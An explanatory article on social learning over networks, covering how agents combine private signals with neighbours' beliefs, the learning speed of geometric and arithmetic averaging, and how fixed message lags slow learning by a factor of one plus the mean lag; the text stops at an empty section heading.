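# Social learning on networks with delayed communication

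## Private evidence, shared beliefs and late messages

In social learning, the members of a group form beliefs about something none of them can observe directly, drawing on their own experience and on what others tell them. Economists model it to understand how farmers adopt a new technique or how investors value an asset. Engineers use nearly the same mathematics to design networks of sensors or robots that must agree on one interpretation of their surroundings. A member of such a group, whether a person or a device, is usually called an "agent".

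Most of this theory assumes that messages between agents arrive on schedule, but many real messages arrive late. An agent may then average its current belief with an old report from a neighbour that may have since changed its belief. The harm depends on who holds the evidence, who listens to whom, and how agents combine what they hear.

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described agents who repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. His agents receive no new evidence after the start. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2011) added a steady flow of private evidence, and much of the later work builds on this version.

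### What one agent learns alone

A *state* is one of finitely many possible descriptions of the world, such as "the drug works" or "the drug does not work", and exactly one state is true. An agent's *belief* at a given time is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states. In every period the agent receives a private *signal*, a random observation whose distribution depends on the true state. The agent knows how likely each signal would be under each state, but not which state is true.

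Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's belief in the true state to its belief in a given false state. Log-odds of 0 mean the agent considers the two states equally likely, log-odds of 4.6 mean odds of about 99 to 1 for the true state, and negative log-odds mean the agent considers the false state more likely. Each signal adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the signal's probability under the true state divided by its probability under the false one.

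*On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi and Jadbabaie, 2011) gives an example with a coin and three states. Heads has probability 1/3 under the true state, 1/4 under the first false state and 3/5 under the second. A toss of heads adds 0.29 to the log-odds of the true state against the first false state and subtracts 0.59 from its log-odds against the second. Tails subtracts 0.12 from the first log-odds and adds 0.51 to the second. No single toss favours the true state over both alternatives, but over many tosses the average gain per toss is positive against each, about 0.017 against the first and 0.145 against the second.

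That average gain is the signal's *informativeness*. For agent $i$ and a false state $\theta$ it is

$$h_i(\theta)=\sum_s \ell_i(s\mid\theta^*)\,\log\frac{\ell_i(s\mid\theta^*)}{\ell_i(s\mid\theta)},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true state and $\ell_i(s\mid\theta)$ is the probability that agent $i$ sees signal $s$ if the state is $\theta$. Statisticians know the quantity as the Kullback-Leibler divergence or relative entropy. It always refers to a particular false state: the coin rules out the second alternative about eight times as fast as the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the signal has the same distribution under both states. In that case, as Molavi (2013), in *Essays on Learning in Social Networks*, points out, the agent cannot tell the two states apart from its own signals however many it collects.

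### Listening to neighbours

An agent in that position needs information from others. The group can provide it if, for every false state, at least one member receives signals that distinguish that state from the true one, even if no member can rule out every false state alone.

A fully rational agent would have to separate the new information in a neighbour's belief from information that the agent itself sent earlier. This takes memory even with two agents. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017) note in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* that one agent can recover the other's latest signal only by comparing the other's current belief with the previous one. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger networks. The standard model therefore assumes that agents use Bayes' rule for their own signals and a simple average for what they hear from others, as if a neighbour's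 latest belief summed up all that the neighbour knows. There is some evidence that people behave more like this. Molavi et al. cite experiments in rural India in which a variant of DeGroot's rule explained participants' choices better than Bayesian models did.

In a directed network, an arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ receives $j$'s messages, but $j$ may not receive $i$'s. The network is *strongly connected* if a chain of arrows leads from every agent to every other. Agent $i$ places a *trust weight* $a_{ij}$ on agent $j$'s belief and a weight $a_{ii}$ on its own, and its weights sum to one.

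There is more than one way to take the average. Suppose an agent believes in the true state with probability 0.5, its neighbour with probability 0.9, and the agent weights the two equally. *Arithmetic averaging*, which Jadbabaie and colleagues use, gives 0.7. *Geometric averaging* works on the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to one. With two states it gives 0.75, because it amounts to averaging the log-odds (0 and 2.2). The geometric rule is the easier one to analyse, since everything in it is a sum:

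$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)+y_i(t+1).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s log-odds in period $t$, and $y_i(t+1)$ is what its new signal adds. Molavi and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about how agents treat their neighbours' reports. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, prove that a broad class of averaging rules, including arithmetic averaging, obeys the same equation if the weights can vary with the agents' current beliefs.

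The numbers depend on whether an agent averages beliefs before or after updating on its new signal. In the equation above, the agent averages first, so the new signal enters in full. In the model of Jadbabaie and colleagues, the agent updates first and then averages its posterior with its neighbours' beliefs, which dilutes the new evidence.

The weights also determine each agent's *influence*, its long-run share in the group's belief. Influence is a set of numbers $v_i$ that add up to one and satisfy

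$$v_i=\sum_j v_j\,a_{ji},$$

so an agent has a lot of influence if influential agents trust it. (In the language of Markov chains, $v$ is the stationary distribution of the matrix of trust weights.) Say agent 1 keeps a weight of 0.9 for itself and gives 0.1 to agent 2, while agent 2 splits its weight evenly between the two. Then agent 1 has influence 5/6 and agent 2 has 1/6. Nothing in this calculation refers to the quality of anyone's signals, and the most influential agent may well be the worst informed.

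### Two agents, one source of evidence

The smallest case that shows the effect of delay has two agents and two states. Agent 1 takes a measurement in every period, with Gaussian noise of variance one. The mean of the measurement differs by about 0.63 between the two states, and for such signals the informativeness is half the square of that difference, or 0.2. The evidence is fairly weak. The log-odds added by a single measurement have a standard deviation of 0.63, so more than a third of the measurements favor the wrong state. Working alone from even odds, agent 1 would need about 23 periods on average to reach log-odds of 4.6.

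(A Gaussian measurement can take infinitely many values, whereas Jadbabaie and colleagues allow only finitely many signals. The geometric rule does not need that restriction. Cemri, Bordignon and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Social Learning*, for example, require only that informativeness be finite.)

Agent 2 also takes a measurement, but the measurement has the same distribution in both states, so its informativeness is zero. Every reading has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves agent 2's log-odds unchanged. Agent 2 can therefore receive evidence only through the term in its equation that contains agent 1's belief.

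Each agent gives weight one half to itself and one half to the other, so each has influence one half. If both start at log-odds of 0, agents 1 and 2 are on average at 0.2 and 0 after the first period, 0.3 and 0.1 after the second, and 0.4 and 0.2 after the third, so agent 2 stays 0.2 behind agent 1.

If the arrow from agent 1 to agent 2 is removed, agent 2 listens only to itself and stays at even odds for good. Agent 1 still gives half its weight to this neighbour, whose belief never changes, so its own log-odds end up fluctuating around 0.4, a belief of about 60%, even though it keeps receiving sound evidence. This cannot happen in a strongly connected network, because whatever agent 1 learns eventually reaches everyone it listens to, and under mild conditions on the signals and weights all agents learn the truth.

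### What counts as lag

In the standard model, agents average the beliefs that their neighbours held at the end of the previous period, so agent 1's measurement in period 1 first affects agent 2's belief in period 2. *Lag* is the delay beyond this one period. The standard model therefore has a lag of zero, and with a lag of three, agents receive beliefs that are three periods older than in the standard model.

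Yao and Li (2025), in *Convergence of time-delayed opinion dynamics with complex interaction types*, write delay into the averaging rule in just this way. An agent's own opinion enters fresh, while its neighbours' opinions enter with a fixed extra age. Their agents receive no private signals (and may distrust one another, which makes some weights negative). With private signals, and a separate lag $d_{ij}$ for each link, the geometric rule becomes

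$$x_i(t+1)=a_{ii}\,x_i(t)+\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,x_j(t-d_{ij})+y_i(t+1).$$

If both links in the two-agent example have a lag of three, agent 2's belief first changes in period 5 instead of period 2, and the lag also slows both agents after that.

It matters that the agent's own belief is up to date. In Yao and Li's second model, which uses continuous time, each agent compares a neighbour's delayed opinion with an equally delayed copy of its own, and that system can behave quite differently.

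Papers also differ in when they record beliefs. In the model of Cemri and colleagues, agents take in their signals first and exchange the updated beliefs within the same period. The beliefs agents hold just before the exchange follow the standard equation exactly, so this is the standard process observed at a different moment. It does not save a period, though it may appear to. Anyone comparing delays across papers has to check when each paper records beliefs before counting periods.

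### Four things called delay

The word "delay" covers several different troubles in this literature.

The equation with $d_{ij}$ describes *slow links*, where every message arrives, but late. *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010), a thesis on averaging in networks, models a node that combines its own value with an outdated value from another node, with an upper limit on how outdated that value can be. *The Statistical Performance of Collaborative Inference* (2015) lists some ordinary causes of delay, such as processors that run at different speeds, latency and limited bandwidth. In its model, each link has its own delay, which is constant over time.

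*Irregular updating* is a property of the agents, not the links. Cemri and colleagues motivate it with three Twitter users, plotting the share of days in each month without a post over more than five years. In their model, an agent is absent at random in some periods, and in one version its listeners add its weight to their own beliefs. Agents never average with an old belief, because an absent neighbour is left out for that period.

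When agents reread old messages, irregular updating can make their information fresher as well as staler. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 AI agents discuss questions over a network. In the main version, all agents read the messages from the previous round. In a variant, each agent updates at random moments, on average once every two steps. An agent that updates late in a step sees what others wrote earlier in that step, but a message from a neighbour that has not updated recently may be several steps old.

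*Lost messages* never arrive. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (2020) models links that fail at random and gives a failed link zero weight for that period. A loss also causes lag if the receiver reuses the last message that got through, because every further loss makes that message one period older.

Message delays, inactive agents and link failures can occur together, and their effects add up. *Robust Asynchronous and Network-Independent Cooperative Learning* (Mojica-Nava, Yanguas-Rojas and Uribe, 2020) bounds each one separately. A message spends at most $L_{del}$ iterations on a link, every agent wakes up at least once every $L_u$ iterations, and a link fails at most $L_f$ times in a row. Because a message may have to wait for its receiver to wake up, its effective delay can reach $L_{del}+L_u-1$ iterations. The guaranteed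 maximum interval between successful deliveries is longer, at $L_u(L_f+1)+L_{del}+L_u-1$ iterations. Even with small bounds of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, the effective delay can reach four iterations and the wait for the next message can reach eight, so an agent may be working with quite old information.

*Distance* delays news in every network where some agents do not hear each other directly, even if every message arrives on time. Take five agents in a ring, each of whom hears only the one before it. News from the first agent needs four periods to reach the fifth. The number of steps between the two agents farthest apart is the network's diameter, which here is four. The lag applies on every link, so with a lag of two, each link takes three periods and the same trip takes twelve. The two-agent example has a diameter of one, so any slowdown in it beyond the standard model comes only from delays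 on the links.

### What the messages contain

The late messages discussed so far have been beliefs. Jadbabaie and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that agents share their beliefs but not their private signals. First, all agents have beliefs about the same states, whereas one agent may not know how to interpret another's signals. Second, private signals are often personal experiences, which are hard to communicate.

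Agents can also share raw signals, which delay affects differently from beliefs. If the state does not change, a measurement from ten periods ago adds as much to the log-odds today as it would have added then, provided the receiver can interpret it and counts it only once. A belief from ten periods ago lacks the evidence that has arrived since, and an agent that averages it with its own belief pulls its own belief back towards that older summary.

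The third possibility is that agents see only what others do. *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2010) distinguishes an agent's own experience, observation of other people's actions and experiences, and communication as sources of information. Molavi and colleagues note that observing an action is equivalent to observing a belief if agents have enough actions to choose from that each choice reveals the belief, as an exact bid might. A decision to buy or not to buy reveals only which side of some threshold the belief lies on, and an observer who sees the decision late learns only which side it was on when the decision was made.

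### Certainty and speed

Whatever the messages contain, we can ask whether all agents in a group with delayed messages become certain of the truth, and how fast. An agent becomes certain if its log-odds for the true state against every false state grow without bound. The speed can be measured by the log-odds an agent gains per period in the long run.

The second question is easy to underrate because many results in the field concern the long run. Oukaci and colleagues point out that a group that learns slowly keeps making decisions based on inaccurate beliefs, and that the harm from those mistakes grows until the group corrects them. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar warn that the relevant long run may exceed a human lifespan. In that case, a guarantee that the group will eventually become certain is of little use without an estimate of how long that will take.

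## How groups reach the truth when beliefs arrive on time

When the lag is zero, each agent uses the beliefs its neighbours held at the end of the previous period. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that a group using arithmetic averages learns the truth under fairly weak conditions, but their theorem does not give the speed of learning. Geometric averages have a simple formula for that speed, so they are the natural baseline for measuring how much delay slows learning.

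### Averaging probabilities

Write $\mu_{i,t}(\theta)$ for the probability that agent $i$ assigns to state $\theta$ in period $t$. Under the arithmetic rule,

$$\mu_{i,t+1}(\theta)=a_{ii}\,\mu_{i,t}(\theta)\,\frac{\ell_i(s_{i,t+1}\mid\theta)}{m_{i,t}(s_{i,t+1})}+\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,\mu_{j,t}(\theta),$$

where $s_{i,t+1}$ is the agent's new signal and $m_{i,t}(s)$ is the probability that the agent, given its beliefs at the time, assigned to seeing signal $s$. The fraction is Bayes' rule. It raises the belief in a state that made the signal more likely than the agent expected, and lowers the belief in a state that made it less likely.

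Suppose both agents in the two-agent example start at even odds, and agent 1's first measurement is twice as likely under the true state as under the false one. Agent 1 updates from 1/2 to 2/3 by Bayes' rule, then averages this with agent 2's belief of 1/2 to reach 7/12, or about 0.58. Agent 2 stays at 1/2 in this period and moves to about 0.54 in the next.

Jadbabaie and colleagues show that every agent's belief in the true state converges to one, with probability one, if four conditions hold:

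- The network is strongly connected.
- Every agent gives some weight to its own updated belief. Otherwise it would throw its signals away.
- At least one agent starts with a positive belief in the true state.
- For every false state, at least one agent receives signals whose distribution differs from the one under the true state.

Only one agent needs to consider the true state possible at the start, and that agent can be at the edge of the network. Each round of averaging passes a little of its belief to whoever listens to it, so after at most $n$ periods all $n$ agents consider the true state possible. The network must be strongly connected, but its shape and the distribution of influence do not otherwise matter. In one of the paper's examples, seven agents sit in a ring, each hearing only the next, and there are seven false states. Each agent's signals can rule out exactly one false state,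 a different one for each agent. An agent alone could not distinguish the true state from the other six false ones, but by sharing beliefs all seven agents learn the truth.

The proof follows a single number, the group's influence-weighted belief in the true state:

$$M_t=\sum_i v_i\,\mu_{i,t}(\theta^*).$$

Averaging alone leaves $M_t$ unchanged, because an agent's influence equals the trust that others (and the agent itself) place in it, weighted by their influence. Only new signals can move it. When the signals come from the true state, the fraction in the arithmetic rule has the expected value

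$$\sum_s \frac{\ell_i(s\mid\theta^*)^2}{m_{i,t}(s)}=1+\sum_s\frac{\big(\ell_i(s\mid\theta^*)-m_{i,t}(s)\big)^2}{m_{i,t}(s)},$$

which is never below one. So $M_t$ may drop after misleading signals, but it never falls in expectation. It also cannot exceed one, and a quantity with both properties must settle down (this is the martingale convergence theorem). Once it has settled, the squared differences must have gone to zero, which means that every agent predicts its next signal with the right probabilities. A similar argument with logarithms rules out the awkward case in which beliefs in the truth themselves go to zero.

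An agent can predict its next signal correctly and still be wrong about the state. The coin lands heads with probability 1/3 under the true state and 1/4 or 3/5 under the two false ones. An agent that puts 76% on the first false state and 24% on the second expects heads with probability 1/3, which is correct. But it expects two heads in a row with probability 0.133, when the correct probability is 0.111. The proof therefore also shows that forecasts of signal sequences of any finite length become correct. This is possible only if the agent's belief in every state it can distinguish from the truth goes to zero.

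For the last step, suppose agent $i$ listens to agent $j$. Then $i$'s belief in a false state is at least $a_{ij}$ times $j$'s belief in that state one period earlier, so $i$'s belief can go to zero only if $j$'s does too. Repeating the argument for the agents that $j$ listens to, and so on, covers every agent in a strongly connected network.

Jadbabaie and colleagues also show that fully Bayesian agents who know the whole network learn under similar conditions, so the simple rule does just as well in the limit. It may well be slower, but the proof establishes only that $M_t$ eventually settles and doesn't give a rate.

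### Averaging log-odds

Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, write the geometric rule as

$$\mu_{i,t+1}(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z_{i,t+1}}\;\ell_i(s_{i,t+1}\mid\theta)\prod_j \mu_{j,t}(\theta)^{a_{ij}},$$

where $Z_{i,t+1}$ makes the probabilities sum to one and the product includes agent $i$ itself. Dividing the expression for the true state by the one for a false state cancels $Z_{i,t+1}$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The result is the familiar linear equation: an agent's new log-odds $x_i(t+1)$ are the trust-weighted average of last period's log-odds plus $y_i(t+1)$, the contribution of its new signal.

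To get the speed, multiply each agent's equation by its influence and add them all up. The trust weights drop out for the same reason as in the arithmetic proof, which leaves

$$\sum_i v_i\,x_i(t+1)=\sum_i v_i\,x_i(t)+\sum_i v_i\,y_i(t+1).$$

The group's weighted log-odds therefore follow a random walk whose average step is $\sum_i v_i h_i(\theta)$. No agent drifts far from this group value, because repeated averaging keeps shrinking old disagreements while each period adds only one new round of them. After division by the number of periods the disagreements vanish, and by the law of large numbers

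$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{x_i(t)}{t}=\sum_j v_j\,h_j(\theta)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is the concentration rate of the geometric rule. In *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014) proved that it holds with probability one in any strongly connected network if all agents start with a positive belief in every state. In their version, agents exchange beliefs after updating on the new signal, which does not change the rate.

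In the two-agent example, both agents have influence 1/2, and their informativeness is 0.2 and 0, so both learn at a rate of 0.1 per period. This is a large gain for agent 2, which could learn nothing alone. Agent 1 would learn at 0.2 per period on its own, so the exchange halves its speed. In the group, agent 1 takes an average of 45 periods instead of 23 to reach log-odds of 4.6, and agent 2 gets there two periods later.

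The loss is general. The rate is a weighted average, and no weighted average exceeds its largest term, so the best-informed agent never becomes certain faster in the group than alone. A single observer who saw all the signals, if they were independent across agents, would simply add up the log-odds and gain $\sum_i h_i(\theta)$ per period. In a group of ten equally informative and equally influential agents, this observer would be ten times as fast as the group. (Averaging also smooths out the noise in individual signals, so agents may be right more often than their modest log-odds suggest.)

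With more than two states, the group rules out each false state at its own rate, and the slowest rate determines how fast the belief in the truth approaches one. Lalitha and colleagues illustrate this with four states arranged in a square. Agent 1 can tell only which column the true state is in, and agent 2 can tell only which row. Agent 1 gives its own belief a weight of 0.9, agent 2 gives its own 0.6, and each gives the rest to the other, so their influences are 0.8 and 0.2. The group rules out the state in the wrong column but the right row at a rate of 0.8 times agent 1's informativeness, and the state in the right column but the wrong row at 0.2 times agent 2's. If both agents are equally well informed, the state in the wrong row takes four times as long to rule out, because agent 2, the only one who can detect it, has a quarter of agent 1's influence.

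The example also shows why engineers like to exchange beliefs rather than raw observations. Each observation consists of 100 numbers and takes up 800 bytes, while a belief over four states takes up 32 bytes.

Nedić and colleagues add two extensions. An agent that receives a signal in only a fraction of the periods contributes that fraction of the signal's informativeness. If no state on the agents' list matches the true distribution of the signals, the group settles on the state that best fits all their observations. In their example, one agent finds the first and second of three states equally plausible, the other finds the second and third equally plausible, and together they settle on the second.

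The rate describes the long run, after the effects of the starting beliefs and the network have faded. Nedić and colleagues bound how long that takes when all agents have equal influence. For any chosen probability $1-\rho$ there is a waiting time after which, with at least that probability, an agent's belief in any false state in period $k$ is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2}\,\gamma_2+\gamma_1\right).$$

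Here $\gamma_2$ is the group's average informativeness against the false state that is hardest to rule out, and it does not depend on the network. The network affects the bound through $\gamma_1$, which sets the length of the initial phase in which the bound is useless. For a common choice of weights on a connected network, $\gamma_1$ grows no faster than $n^2\log n$, so going from 10 agents to 100 can multiply the initial phase by about 200. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many networks will have a shorter initial phase.

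They also propose a faster rule in which agents use the previous period's beliefs and signal likelihoods as well as current beliefs. It reduces the growth to $n\log n$, or a factor of about 20 in the same comparison. The rule requires a fixed network with two-way links, and every agent must know a reasonably close upper bound on the number of agents.

### Which rule is faster

Suppose two agents assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 to a false state and weight each other equally. The arithmetic mean is about 0.05. The geometric mean is 0.01, and with two states, rescaling the probabilities to sum to one hardly changes it. If the second agent's probability were one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still be about 0.05, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.00001. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the agent who gives the false state the higher probability.

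In the two-agent example, suppose both agents update first and then average their beliefs. After a while they share a small belief $m$ in the false state. Agent 1's next measurement multiplies its belief by roughly $r$, the probability of the measurement under the false state divided by its probability under the true one, while agent 2's belief stays at $m$. The new average is $m(1+r)/2$ under the arithmetic rule and about $m\sqrt{r}$ under the geometric one. Two measurements with $r=1/2$ and $r=2$ should cancel out, and they do under the geometric rule, but the arithmetic rule leaves the belief in the false state 12.5% higher than before. Averaged over all possible measurements, that belief shrinks at a rate of about 0.048 per period under the arithmetic rule, less than half of the geometric rate of 0.1.

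Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* that when agents exchange updated beliefs, belief in a false state falls exponentially under both rules. They also show that each rule has a single rate for all agents, and that the arithmetic rule is never faster than the geometric rule. If every pair of agents has at least one source in common (which may be one of the pair), the geometric rule is strictly faster unless all agents observe exactly the same data. The arithmetic rate has no simple formula in general because it depends on a long product of random matrices.

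Learning is slower still under the original timing of Jadbabaie and colleagues, which lets in only the share $a_{ii}$ of each new signal. In the two-agent example, this timing limits the rate to 0.05, whichever average the agents use. In simulation, the rule of Lalitha and colleagues learns faster than an earlier upper bound for the arithmetic rule, which equals the geometric rate times a constant below one.

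The gap can become enormous if one agent is both badly informed and stubborn. Kayaalp and colleagues show that the arithmetic rate of the whole group cannot exceed

$$-\log a_{ii}+h_i(\theta)$$

for any agent $i$ that gives weight to itself. Take an agent that keeps a weight of 0.99 for itself and whose informativeness is 0.01. Averaging with others can reduce its belief in a false state by at most 1% per period, and its own signals reduce it by about another 1%. Everyone who gives this agent any weight at all, directly or through others, retains some of that belief. The group's rate is therefore at most about 0.02.

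If the only other agent has an informativeness of 1 and gives the stubborn agent a weight of just 0.001, the stubborn agent's influence is 1/11 and the geometric rate is about 0.91. Under the arithmetic rule, giving a stubborn agent little trust does not prevent it from slowing the group's learning.

The geometric rule also has a weakness: one agent can make the whole group rule out a state by assigning it probability zero, because any product that includes a zero is zero. Nedić and colleagues note that the zero spreads to every agent, and if that state is the true one, no later evidence can restore it. With arithmetic averaging, a zero does little damage, and one agent who considers the truth possible is enough to keep the group from ruling it out. Kayaalp and colleagues therefore suggest that the arithmetic rule can be more robust against agents who attack the group. The geometric rule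 is the better choice for speed if every agent is honest and gives every state some probability, which is easier to ensure in a network of sensors than in a society.

### One belief in place of a whole history

Both rules rest on what Molavi and colleagues call *imperfect recall*, the assumption that a neighbour's current belief sums up everything the neighbour knows. This assumption still allows agents to combine beliefs in many ways, and the researchers examine which further assumptions lead to each rule.

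Two mild conditions are that renaming the states must not affect how agents reason, and that a neighbour's stronger belief in a state must raise the agent's own. The choice between the geometric and arithmetic rules depends on what the agent may ignore. If its relative odds for two states depend only on its own and its neighbours' relative odds for those two, it must use the geometric rule's weighted sums of log-odds. If its belief in a state depends only on its own and its neighbours' beliefs in that same state, it must use the arithmetic rule's weighted sum of probabilities. With three or more states, no rule can have both properties.

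The obvious objection to imperfect recall is that it counts evidence twice. If an agent hears the same view from three neighbours, two of whom are repeating the third, it cannot tell their reports from three independent confirmations. Double counting happens even in the two-agent example. Suppose a measurement adds 1 to agent 1's log-odds in period 1. In period 2, agent 1 keeps half of that and agent 2 receives the other half. In period 3, agent 1 averages its half with agent 2's half, treating agent 2's half as new evidence even though it came from agent 1's own measurement.

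A rational agent would recognise the echo and remove it. Molavi and colleagues describe a class of networks in which Bayesian agents also add up weighted log-odds, but use all past reports and may give older ones negative weights, which subtract what the agent already knew. In the two-agent example, both agents would then gain 0.2 per period, with agent 2 one period behind.

The objection is correct, but the group still learns as long as each agent's weights sum to one. In the example, the echoes never add up to more than the original measurement, and each agent ends up counting it at half its proper value, because each round of averaging that repeats the evidence also discounts it. In general, a signal ends up with a weight equal to the influence of the agent who received it, whereas a rational observer would count every independent signal in full. The harm is that beliefs are too cautious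 and that the signals' relative weights reflect who trusts whom rather than how good the evidence is.

Molavi and colleagues call a rule *unanimous* if an agent whose neighbours all share its belief keeps that belief. For both averages, this means the weights sum to one. They show that unanimity ensures that the total weight of the signals an agent has taken in keeps growing, and that the share of any single signal in that total goes to zero.

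The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a family of power means, in which agents raise probabilities to some power $\xi$, average them, take the $\xi$-th root and rescale. The geometric mean is the limit as $\xi$ goes to 0, the arithmetic mean has $\xi=1$, and the harmonic mean has $\xi=-1$. All agents learn if $\xi$ lies between −1 and 1, which puts the arithmetic mean at the upper end of the range. The paper shows that outside this range learning can fail even with unanimous rules, because agents may become certain of a false state or never become certain at all.

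### Failures on time

Even when messages arrive on time, a group can fail to learn the truth because no agent's signals rule out a particular false state. Jadbabaie and colleagues give an example in which two agents each toss a coin in every period. In one state the coins always land on the same side, and in the other they always land on opposite sides. Comparing one pair of tosses would reveal the state. But each coin is fair in both states, so neither agent's own tosses change its belief. The agents come to agree and assign the right probabilities to their own tosses, but they never learn which state is true.

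In other cases the information exists but does not reach everyone, as in the two-agent example when agent 2 cannot hear agent 1. Jadbabaie and colleagues show that agent 1 would then remain uncertain even if its signals revealed the state with certainty. If agent 1 gave a weight of 1/2 to agent 2, and agent 2 stayed at even odds, the arithmetic rule would keep agent 1's belief in the false state at 1/4. Agent 1 would have learned the truth from its first signal if it had ignored agent 2. Lalitha and colleagues get a similar result in their four-state example when they remove one arrow, so that agent 1 no longer hears agent 2. Agent 1 remains undecided between two states that only agent 2 can tell apart. Agent 2 keeps receiving the evidence it needs but also keeps averaging with an undecided neighbour, so its belief swings back and forth without settling.

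Agents can also cut themselves off gradually, which Molavi and colleagues model by letting the weights on neighbours shrink over time. If the weights shrink more slowly than $1/t$, everyone still learns at an exponential rate. In a network where everyone hears everyone, weights that shrink like $1/t^{1.5}$ still lead to the truth, but the log-odds of an agent that depends on others grow only like the square root of time. If the weights shrink faster than $1/t^2$ in such a network, some agents remain uncertain for ever under some signal distributions. In networks with a larger diameter, a slower decline is enough to cause this, because the shrinking weights are applied at more steps as information travels.

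Learning also fails if the weights do not sum to one. With a sum below one, agents keep discounting what they have already learned. If both agents in the example weight each belief by 0.45 instead of 0.5, their log-odds end up fluctuating around 1.1 and 0.9, which correspond to beliefs of 75% and 71%. More measurements do not help, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives.

A sum above one is more dangerous. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, study agents for whom such a sum arises naturally. In the first exchange, each neighbour's belief rests only on an independent private signal, so adding the neighbours' log-odds is correct. These agents have no memory, so they repeat the same calculation in every later period, when the beliefs they hear already contain one another's evidence, and they count that evidence again without discounting it.

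Suppose the two agents in the example add their log-odds in every period instead of averaging them. The sum of their log-odds then doubles each period before the new measurement arrives. The first measurement gets half of the total weight, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth, while all measurements after the tenth together get less than a thousandth. Both agents quickly become extremely confident, and with a probability of about 29% they become certain of the false state. Molavi and colleagues prove that this kind of mislearning has a positive probability under a broad class of rules that amplify shared beliefs.

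Rahimian and Jadbabaie find that their memoryless agents are sure to learn only if the network is a directed circle. On a circle each agent hears one other, so its weights sum to one. In every other strongly connected network at least one agent hears two or more. The matrix of weights then has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) above one, so old log-odds grow exponentially. Agents can avoid this by each picking one neighbour at random in every period and ignoring the rest. All agents then learn exponentially fast in any strongly connected network, at a rate that is again a weighted average of their informativeness.

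## What a fixed lag does to averaged beliefs

A group with a fixed lag still learns, but permanently more slowly. Under the geometric rule, the lag divides every agent's learning speed by one plus the mean lag, so a mean lag of one halves the speed and a mean lag of two cuts it to a third. The group therefore falls further and further behind a group without lags, whereas it would stay only a few periods behind if late messages just made agents wait.

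Real delays fluctuate, so a fixed lag is an idealisation. Tsianos and Rabbat (2012), in *The Impact of Communication Delays on Distributed Consensus Algorithms*, consider machine learning on clusters of computers, where a message can be many megabytes and a processor does a lot of work before it arrives. They accept a fixed delay as an average if the true delay does not vary too much. *Delay-Tolerant Augmented-Consensus-based Distributed Directed Optimization* (2025) gives another reason for assuming a fixed lag: routes through many networks stay the same for long periods, so each link's delay is nearly constant, though delays differ between links.

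### The speed of learning with a lag

Recall the geometric rule with a lag of $d_{ij}$ on the link from agent $j$ to agent $i$:

$$x_i(t+1)=a_{ii}\,x_i(t)+\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,x_j(t-d_{ij})+y_i(t+1).$$

Suppose that after a while everyone's log-odds grow by the same average amount $r$ per period. Agent $i$'s average log-odds are then $rt+c_i$, where the constant $c_i$ measures how far the agent is ahead of the others or behind them. A belief that is $d_{ij}$ periods old is lower than the sender's current belief by $r\,d_{ij}$. Putting this into the rule and cancelling $rt$ on both sides gives

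$$r+c_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,c_j-r\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,d_{ij}+h_i(\theta).$$

Now multiply each agent's equation by its influence $v_i$ and add them all up. The constants $c_i$ cancel for the same reason that the trust weights dropped out without a lag. What remains is

$$r=\sum_i v_i\,h_i(\theta)-r\,D,\qquad D=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}v_i\,a_{ij}\,d_{ij},$$

and therefore

$$r=\frac{\sum_i v_i\,h_i(\theta)}{1+D}.$$

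The *mean lag* $D$ is the average age of everything that agents put into their beliefs, where an agent's own belief has a lag of zero. An extra period of lag on a link matters a lot if the receiver is influential and gives the sender a large weight, and hardly at all otherwise.

The line before the final formula shows the source of the loss. An agent that gives weight $a_{ij}$ to an old message puts that much less weight on current belief, and so on the evidence that has arrived since the neighbour sent the message. The next message will include that evidence but lack newer evidence. In every period, part of the new evidence only makes up for this shortfall, and the rest raises the group's log-odds.

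No finite lag can stop learning altogether. When a group learns slowly, its old beliefs differ little from its current ones, so old messages slow learning less. The growth rate settles where new evidence is just enough to make up the shortfall from old messages and sustain the growth. This rate is positive whenever the group has any evidence.

The factor $1+D$ is the same for every false state, so the group rules out all false states more slowly by the same proportion, and the hardest state to rule out remains the hardest. A lag on one agent's messages slows the whole group, including agents who never hear from that agent directly, but it does not reduce the relative weight of that agent's evidence.

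No published work on social learning appears to state this formula. The closest result comes from engineering. *Distributed Decision Through Self-Synchronizing Sensor Networks in the Presence of Propagation Delays* (Scutari, Barbarossa and Pescosolido, 2007) studies sensors in continuous time. Each sensor takes one measurement, feeds a constant based on it into its state, and keeps adjusting that state towards the delayed states of its neighbours. All states end up growing at the same rate, given by a formula that includes the delay on every link. Substituting steady growth into the model's equation gives the same structure as above, a weighted average of the inputs divided by a quantity that increases with the delays.

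### Two agents with a lag of four

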